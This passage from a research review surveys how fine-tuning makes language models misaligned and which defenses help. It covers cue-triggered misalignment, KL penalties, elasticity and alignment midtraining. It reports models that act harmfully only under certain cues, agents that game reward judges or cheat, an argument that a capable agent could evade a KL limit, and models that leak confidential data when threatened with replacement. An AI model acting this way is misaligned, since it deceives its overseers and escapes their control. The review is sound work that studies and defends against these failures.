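Most tests of these defenses use general questions unrelated to the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues showed that this can make a defense look more effective than it is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good conversational answers. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

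They then asked the same questions but told the models to answer inside a Python template, which resembled the coding data. With only 20% insecure code in training, the misalignment rates were now 22.3% and 31.2%. The answers were harmful in ways unrelated to code, so the models had learned more than how to write insecure programs.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a dataset in which a fifth of the examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

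Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in the Python format. This was about ten times the rate without that format, but still very low.

Inoculation prompting also left cues that could trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking", which had no such effect on the original model. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In a separate experiment with false answers to trivia questions, when the training instruction was repeated, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on the model's own outputs, compared with 21.6% after training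 on another model's.

These results seriously qualify the success of interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues added far less good data than Dubiński and colleagues did, and mainly tested general questions and questions from the harmful subject separately. A model that passed both tests could still give broadly harmful answers when a general question resembled the training data. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment is strongest on inputs similar to that data.

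Response length can also make recovery look better than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. When the lengths were similar, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Stopping earlier

A developer can also avoid some of the damage by training less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learned the intended task before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of performance on the task. Lowering the learning rate, an option for developers who can't save intermediate versions, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

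The same paper found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with reports of the effect in models hundreds of times smaller. Different training data may explain some of the disagreement, since training Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model on insecure code produced much less misalignment than training it on bad advice.

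Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success finding a narrow solution. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong case of a model with better general behavior and an equal or lower training loss. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because stopping early generally leaves a higher training loss. Early stopping may thus avoid the broad solution only by learning the narrow task less completely.

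### Averaging with an aligned model

Weight averaging can restore refusals lost through fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three aligned language models on reasoning, medical conversations, code and software tool use. The models then complied with more harmful requests. Averaging their weights with those of the original models, as in WiSE-FT, often brought compliance close to its original level while preserving or improving performance on the new task. But the training data were harmless and the tests used direct harmful requests, so the study doesn't show whether averaging can undo emergent misalignment.

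Zhou and Rodolà (2026) ran the closest test in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They took LoRA corrections that had made Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B broadly misaligned and averaged them with corrections trained on unrelated harmless tasks. As the harmless share increased, broad misalignment fell faster than the narrow behavior. For a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, a mixture with 40% of the harmless correction kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the harmful medical behavior. An equal mixture kept 1% of the broad misalignment.

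This is a worse trade-off than interleaving achieved in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, where selected examples cut broad misalignment from training on medical advice to about 7% of its undefended rate and left the medical behavior intact. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ. Zhou and Rodolà also warn that after averaging is used to clean up a suspicious model, the model may pass a test for broad misalignment while the narrow harm remains.

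Averaging two corrections gave little protection when each had produced broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà averaged a correction trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, and the result kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment in every mixture they tried.

In these experiments, the second model always had its own correction. Ordinary WiSE-FT would instead average the misaligned model with the aligned model it came from. Neither Zhou and Rodolà nor Farn and colleagues tried this on an emergently misaligned model. None of the comparisons of defenses described here tested LP-FT.

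## Does staying close to the pretrained model help or hinder lasting alignment?

Many defenses against emergent misalignment keep a model close to an aligned version of itself. Alignment training usually starts further back, from a base model that has only learned to predict text. The hope that robust fine-tuning will help at this stage rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model a broad grasp of human norms.
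2. Alignment data cover few situations, so they leave the model's behavior elsewhere undetermined.
3. The less alignment training changes the model, the more it keeps using that grasp in situations the data don't cover.

If all three premises are true, a model that learns good behavior with little drift should also behave well in unfamiliar situations. CoinRun and InstructGPT illustrate how training can leave behavior undetermined, but the premises about norms and drift are more doubtful.

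### Knowing norms and following them

Base models learn a lot about people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect emotional content from language models' internal activity, and the classifiers worked as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones. *R²A* (2026) summarizes the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which holds that pretraining enables a model to simulate many characters, and that later training and the conversation shape which one it expresses. If so, alignment training would only have to select a decent assistant from these characters rather than build one from nothing.

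But the model can still produce the other characters, so the comparison with CLIP fails here. Moving a fine-tuned CLIP model back toward the zero-shot model moves it toward mostly right answers. A base language model predicts well when it continues an honest doctor's letter honestly and a swindler's email dishonestly, and a better grasp of norms may even make the swindler's email more convincing.

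*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) provides evidence on whether a base model leans toward intended behavior by default. In 20 decision scenarios with neutral prompts, a Llama base model gave the option consistent with alignment training an average probability of 49% and favored it in 10. A small test of one model can't settle the question, but the results show no sign of a good default for gentle fine-tuning to preserve.

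### Does less drift carry good behavior further?

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and in other domains. They converted both rates with the probit function, which turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. Plotted against each other, the converted rates fell close to a straight line, much as ImageNet models do when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their ordinary accuracy. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell along the same line.

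Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so gentler training reduced the spread of a persona mainly by weakening it in the training domain too. For example, if a model shows a trait in 90% of answers in the training domain and 50% elsewhere, then on a line of slope 1, gentler training that cuts the first rate to 70% would cut the second to about 22%.

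Less spread is welcome when the trait is harmful, but developers want honesty to spread. If good traits spread in a similar way, gentler training would leave the model behaving like the base model in more situations. Training only the later layers still taught the model unsafe behavior strongly in one domain, but the behavior spread less to others. This method could also limit the spread of good behavior.

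### Which model to stay close to

The effect of a penalty depends on its reference model. Suppose that on a certain prompt the base model misleads the user 20% of the time and an aligned model does so 0.1% of the time. A KL penalty on a new model would be:

| New model's behavior | KL from base model | KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads 20% of the time | 0 | 0.88 |
| Misleads 0.1% of the time | 0.22 | 0 |

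If the reference is the base model, the penalty discourages honesty in the new model, but if the reference is the aligned model, it discourages a return to misleading people.

RLHF usually lets a model move away from a fixed reference model but penalizes it for doing so. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how developers typically use the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning as the reference, which may still give some of the bad answers that reinforcement learning should remove. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the penalty then conflicts with removing those answers. If the reference model gives bad outputs any probability, so does the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty, and making them rarer than they are under that policy lowers this total.

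In later fine-tuning, developers can keep the new model close to one that is already aligned. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalizes the divergence of the aligned model from the new one on alignment examples. This penalty also preserves any flaws the aligned model has.

When cheating can earn reward, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model helps only if the base model cheats less than the model that training would otherwise produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that some cheating answers could also earn. In one setting, training reduced the share of cheating answers by about 10 percentage points relative to the base model. A strong KL penalty canceled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training without the penalty produced a policy that always cheated, so the base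 model's mixture of honest and cheating answers would have been preferable.

### Elasticity

Alignment that leaves a model close to its pretrained state may also be easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare fine-tuned models to stretched springs. They define inverse alignment as returning an aligned model to within a small distance of its original behavior, using far less data than the alignment took. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can do this.

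Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. If the model gives a token probability p, the token takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts text well therefore compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset perfectly, and it achieves the best overall compression by favoring the patterns of the largest dataset.

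Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller disturbance D₃, such as later fine-tuning data. They derive that the disturbance changes the model's fit to each of the other datasets in inverse proportion to its size:

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here ΔKL is the change in divergence between the model and each dataset. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, a disturbance that changes the model's divergence from the pretraining set by 0.001 changes its divergence from the alignment set by about 1. The model therefore loses its alignment long before it loses its general language ability.

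However, the experiments matter more than the proof, because the theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data usually have extra influence, which is why fine-tuned models forget. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

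Ji and colleagues tested resistance, a model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They saved three versions of a model during one run of supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training loss was lower when later versions trained on earlier versions' answers in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss is also lower on more predictable text, so part of the difference could arise because earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

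In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, using different amounts of data, and then briefly training them on the opposite behavior. Models that had been trained on more data for the first behavior started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained distribution. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, declined faster at first and more slowly later. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to the effects of individual training examples.

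The models with the most safety training lost their safe behavior fastest. They had presumably also moved furthest from the pretrained model, so these results don't simply favor moving further from it. Training on more examples of the same kind made the safe behavior stronger but didn't make it last.

### Does the pull come from pretraining?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of rebound. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. The change is the sum of a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force at a given point in an answer is

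R = −π₊ Σ (p₊ᵢ)² + π₋ Σ (p₋ᵢ)².

Here π₊ is the probability that the finished answer will be acceptable, and π₋ is 1 − π₊. Among acceptable answers, p₊ᵢ is the probability that the next token is i, and p₋ᵢ is the corresponding probability among unacceptable ones. Each sum is large when answers of that type are nearly all alike.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and its harmful answers have ten equally likely first words. If every refusal begins with the same word, R is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely first words, R is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Varying the refusals reduces the pull toward harmful answers to about one eleventh of its original size.

 

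Nothing in R refers to the pretraining data. If the new training data matched the model's current answers exactly, the driving force would cancel R and the model would not change. The rebound appears when the data stop supporting the current behavior, whether that behavior is good or bad. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base models on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones. Misalignment fell steeply within a few steps of the switch.

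They also trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe to begin with, and they lost safety faster in later training even when compared with other models at the same level of safety. This happened even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Shallow alignment therefore comes partly from the data, and a developer can address that part without deciding how far the weights should move.

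Earlier training also had effects that didn't show in the models' behavior. Huang and colleagues took models whose behavior had returned to its original level and retrained them on the first dataset. The models that had originally trained more on that dataset relearned it faster. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this difference between models that behave alike. The effect also applies to bad behavior, so a misaligned model repaired by later training may relapse quickly. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the experiments test its predictions but don't measure the two forces directly.

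### Fine-tuning nearby can keep a bad rule

Staying close to the pretrained model can also preserve a flawed way of solving the task. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. For example, a model that recognizes animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second model's predictions.

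They conjecture that two models use different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss connects their weights, even after reordering equivalent units. Connected models can sometimes use different mechanisms too, if those mechanisms are similarly complex. But in their experiments, models that stayed connected to the pretrained model after fine-tuning generally kept its mechanism.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained an image classifier on small photographs, 60% of which contained a little box whose position indicated the category. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes. A model that ignored the box would score about the same in each of the first three columns below. It would score about 10% in the last column, where the box still indicates the original category but the picture is random.

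| Accuracy (%) | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Random picture, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| LP-FT | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did well on clean photographs but still followed the box whenever one appeared. The linear theory of feature distortion suggests that this happens because training doesn't change a model's response to directions missing from the data, so bad features are preserved along with good ones. Similarly, alignment training may not change the base model's response to kinds of situations that the training data never include.

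Connectivity-based fine-tuning, Lubana and colleagues' own method, breaks the connection by raising the loss at points on the line between the old and new weights. It also trains the model to compute similar average features with and without the box. This requires examples with the box, so the developer must already know about the shortcut. On a harder dataset with 100 categories, the method reduced reliance on the box much less reliably.

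Ordinary fine-tuning with a large learning rate could also remove the shortcut, but it risks distorting useful features. These experiments used small networks with artificial cues, so they show that gentle fine-tuning can hide a bad rule but don't measure how often this happens in language models.

### How a capable agent could satisfy a KL limit

A KL limit can fail even when the base model learned only from people who behaved well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that maximizes a flawed reward while staying close to a base model that imitates trusted people.

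The limit restricts how far the agent can diverge from the base model, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose those people never take a certain harmful action, but the base model gives it a 1% probability because of uncertainty. An agent that matches the base model exactly also takes the action 1% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is zero. The people's divergence from the base model is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

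Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent could exploit the base model's uncertainty. The theorem's base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns some weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on explanations that are shorter programs. For any explanation of how the people act, there is a variant in which they act the same way until some event E and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If E has never happened, the two explanations have made identical predictions, so past data can't distinguish between them.

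The variant needs only a slightly longer program. If that program is 20 bits longer, the variant gets about a millionth of the original's weight. After E happens, the agent can switch to the reward-maximizing behavior with a total KL divergence of about ln(2²⁰), or 13.9, however long it keeps acting. More training data increases this divergence extremely slowly, because something simple and unprecedented can nearly always still happen.

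The argument depends on strong assumptions. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, and real networks may not give every possibility some probability or favor short programs as it does. The agent must also be capable enough to find a strategy with nearly maximal reward, that strategy must be harmful, and the KL limit must be loose enough to let the agent switch to it.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by using Mixtral, an open base model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral, higher than many real replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages,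 because the base model soon assigned a high probability to more of them.

A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Spreading the same budget over longer conversations didn't make silence less frequent, so a low average divergence per token can be misleading. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect a base model into simple, unusual behavior with little total divergence, but it doesn't confirm that reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple.

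Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the people's behavior assigns to it, and the leftover probability goes to asking for help. If three plausible explanations give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%, and an agent with a finite KL limit can never take it. With high probability, this limit is at least as strict as one based on the people's actual behavior. But no one has found a practical way to compute the reference, and it could prevent an agent from getting good results with methods people would not have used.

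### What KL limits do in practice

A KL penalty still limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the reference model. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy under the penalty can make an answer at most e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.455, as in the earlier examples, the limit is nine times, so an answer with a probability of one in a million stays below one in 100,000. The guarantee weakens when an agent collects reward over many steps. With ten such rewards and the same penalty on the whole sequence, the limit rises to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion times.

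*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account, also explains that the penalty keeps a policy's answers close to the kinds the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. Cohen and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. GPT-3.5 preferred the teacher with a 10-nat budget to the one with a 20-nat budget in 82% of comparisons. But it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher in 85%, so the tighter limit reduced the damage without preventing it.

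Other evidence is less favorable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with an automated judge, using KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited the training judge's flaws to a similar degree at every weight. The paper notes that this result agrees with a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that some recent developers leave out the KL penalty.

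### Good dispositions learned early

Elasticity could also work in favor of alignment. Under Ji and colleagues' theorem, the larger dataset has the more lasting influence whatever it contains, so a model that learned good dispositions during pretraining might return to them after a disturbance. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect early learning to last. It extracted internal directions for character traits from early versions of a base model, and adding these directions to the fully trained assistant still changed its behavior.

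Developers can push a model either way along a lasting direction, though, so its persistence doesn't guarantee good behavior. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduced desired values from the start of pretraining. The resulting base model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary base model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after further training tied the values to the assistant's persona, so even a base model worth staying close to may need alignment training to bring out its values.

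## Can alignment be made part of what later fine-tuning preserves?

Besides protecting a model during fine-tuning, developers who control its earlier training can teach it the desired dispositions early and hope that later training preserves them along with everything else it has learned. One way is to mix documents about good behavior into pretraining. Alignment midtraining instead trains a finished base model on such documents before it learns to follow instructions, which takes much less compute because it doesn't require a new pretraining run. Both methods use ordinary prose, such as articles, stories and reports, rather than example conversations.

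### Why early lessons might last

Elasticity is one reason to expect early training to last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) gives another, using a two-layer linear network like the one used to explain feature distortion. In this network, a feature whose weights are zero in both layers gets no gradient, so later training can't start using a feature that pretraining never used. It has to teach a new skill by changing features that other tasks share.

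In an invented example, each input has two numbers, and the second is nonzero only in data about the new skill. The target output is 1 on (1, 0) in pretraining, 3 on (1, 1) for the skill, and 0 on (1, 0) in a later fine-tuning task.

| | Weights after learning the skill | Output on (1, 1) | Weights after later fine-tuning | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill data only after pretraining | (3, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
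| Some skill data in pretraining | (1, 2) | 3 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The two models perform the skill equally well at first. The first model then loses it completely, while the second keeps most of it because training on the later data doesn't change the second weight. The share of skill data in pretraining can be small, as long as it makes the feature strong enough for the network to learn.

Feng and colleagues tested this with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In the clearest experiment, they pretrained several versions of the smaller model, each with a different share of a music dataset in its pretraining data, from none to all of it. They then trained each version on the music until it stopped improving. All the versions reached nearly the same loss on music, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, those that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

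Those versions had also seen more music in total. When Feng and colleagues fixed the total at one pass through the data, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. Early exposure again gave a better balance between old and new skills across their wider tests, which included instruction data and the larger model. But they measured loss on text, not behavior, and the later training was always supervised.

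### Equal refusals that don't last equally

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a similar hidden difference in how well models keep refusing harmful requests. They made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, then gave all six the same SFT, which included examples of refusals. One copy trained on ordinary web pages before SFT, and another on safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

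After SFT, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Lu and colleagues then trained them further with either RL on finding greatest common divisors or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Neither method was meant to affect safety, but both reduced refusals.

| Drop in refusal rate (points) | Web text last | Safety text last |
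|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RL | 16.9 | 6.1 |

Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety copy didn't keep more refusals by learning less.

However, the safety text helped only when it came last. In one comparison, models were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first, about as much as with web text alone. This counts against the simple idea that models retain longest what they learn first.

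The benefit also shrank with more earlier pretraining. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of the refusal rate after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 3 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. A developer of a large model would presumably need much more safety text. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy had kept a general tendency to refuse, which is only part of what developers want.

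### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained to act as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

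The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations, but they generated none for the rest. These are the results before any instruction training.

| Misaligned choices (%) | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45 | 40 |
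| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 |

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action on 9% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the documents late kept most of the benefit. In a comparison of different starting points, models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO when the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end, and 13.2% of the time when they appeared throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

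The later training did little to challenge what the documents had taught. Its safety examples were mostly about users' harmful requests, not AIs deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and it included no RL. Tice and colleagues found that the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

One result suggests that early dispositions don't always persist. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to remove.

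### The same documents before reasoning training

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AIs, another on as many tokens of those about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

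On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents. The gaps mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents. In seven conversational tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored about the same, though the aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned copy on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies showed no consistent difference on tests that let them use tools or write code.

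On every conversational test, models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Alignment also improved during RL on every conversational test except blackmail, so there may have been less left for the documents to improve.

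A much smaller study also found that unrelated training can erase the benefit. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favored the documents, however, because they supplied about 27 times as many training tokens on the topic. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

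### Explaining the reasons for good behavior

The documents can also describe the model that developers are training. Some AI companies publish a model spec or constitution, which sets out how their models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic and its fellows program trained base models on documents that discuss such a spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the desired behavior.

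Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents giving the first explanation and another copy on documents giving the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. As in CoinRun, the training examples fitted two goals, but here the earlier documents influenced which one the model adopted.

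In a more realistic test, models managed a company's email. Each model found out that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. This situation was far from anything in the fine-tuning examples, which were all short conversations.

| Harmful actions (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
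| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining alone did much worse than midtraining combined with fine-tuning. But adding midtraining cut the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, however, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining. Both versions took almost no harmful actions by then, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

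Explaining the rules also helped. When the spec listed only rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% when the spec explained the values behind the rules.

A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar method on a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The documents described Gemini as having certain good traits, and the fine-tuning examples showed it giving difficult advice in single replies. The tests were very different from these examples. In one, the model had to avoid confirming a simulated therapy client's delusions over a long conversation. In another, an automated auditor adapted its tactics over five turns to make the model violate a trait. Fine-tuning on the examples improved results on every alignment test. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of them and often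 added to the benefit of fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's team needed weeks to make midtraining work, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could also list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation, so a model's answers about its values are weak evidence that midtraining has worked.

### A charter overridden by 164 examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training is less helpful. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained some models on documents about AIs that follow the charter, others on documents about AIs that maximize profit, and a control group on unrelated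 text.

After basic instruction training, the models learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. Baines and colleagues then tested them on cases where the two favored different crews. In some runs, they replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with cases that favored profit over the charter. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

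| Charter-following choices (%) | Charter documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|
| All examples fit both motives | 90 | 37 |
| 2% favor profit | 13 | 5 |
| 2% favor the charter | 92 | 77 |

When the examples were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined which motive the model followed. But the 164 conflicting examples removed most of that effect, and with them, increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised charter-following only from 13% to 17%. In the opposite test, 164 examples that favored the charter cut the profit-seeking of the model trained on profit documents from 92% to 46%.

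The number is small, but these were the only examples in the fine-tuning data that could distinguish the two motives, and they all favored the same one. Small numbers of such examples can also help, as they did in CoinRun. Here, when 2% of the examples favored the charter, even the control model reached 77%. So a developer who knows which motives to separate may need only a few examples, but a few mistakes in the training data could do as much harm.

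The conflicting examples hardly changed the model's answers about the charter, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed their effect. The model still answered questions about the rules correctly, recited them, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as the model trained without those examples.

### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

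Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that never appear in the fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned models on cases decided by five of the charter's seven rules, always with the charter's choice as the answer. The models learned those five rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On cases decided by the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after charter midtraining, compared with 19% for the control. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

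Midtraining was much more effective when some of the documents included worked examples of decisions. In a separate test with Gemma 3 12B and ambiguous fine-tuning examples, midtraining with such documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, compared with 37% when the documents only described the rules. This is a problem for developers who hope to describe good behavior in situations they can't demonstrate.

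The charter may be an unusually hard test of this hope. Its tie-breaking rules are fairly arbitrary, so a model can't work out a missing rule from the others or from a general concern for fairness. Li and colleagues' documents explained why the desired behavior was good, which could help a model with cases that no rule mentions. But Baines and colleagues also got a poor result in a second experiment, which used an invented version of Python. As fine-tuning continued, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often.

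RL weakened the effect of midtraining too. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on the ambiguous cases using RL without written reasoning, charter midtraining made a difference of only about 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues repeated parts of Li and colleagues' work. They ran the cheese experiment on six models and tested whether the documents and the cheese conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was clearly larger in six of 12 comparisons and marginally larger in another. The documents about American values made several models more pro-American even without cheese training, so they were partly teaching the values directly, not only changing what the models learned from the conversations.

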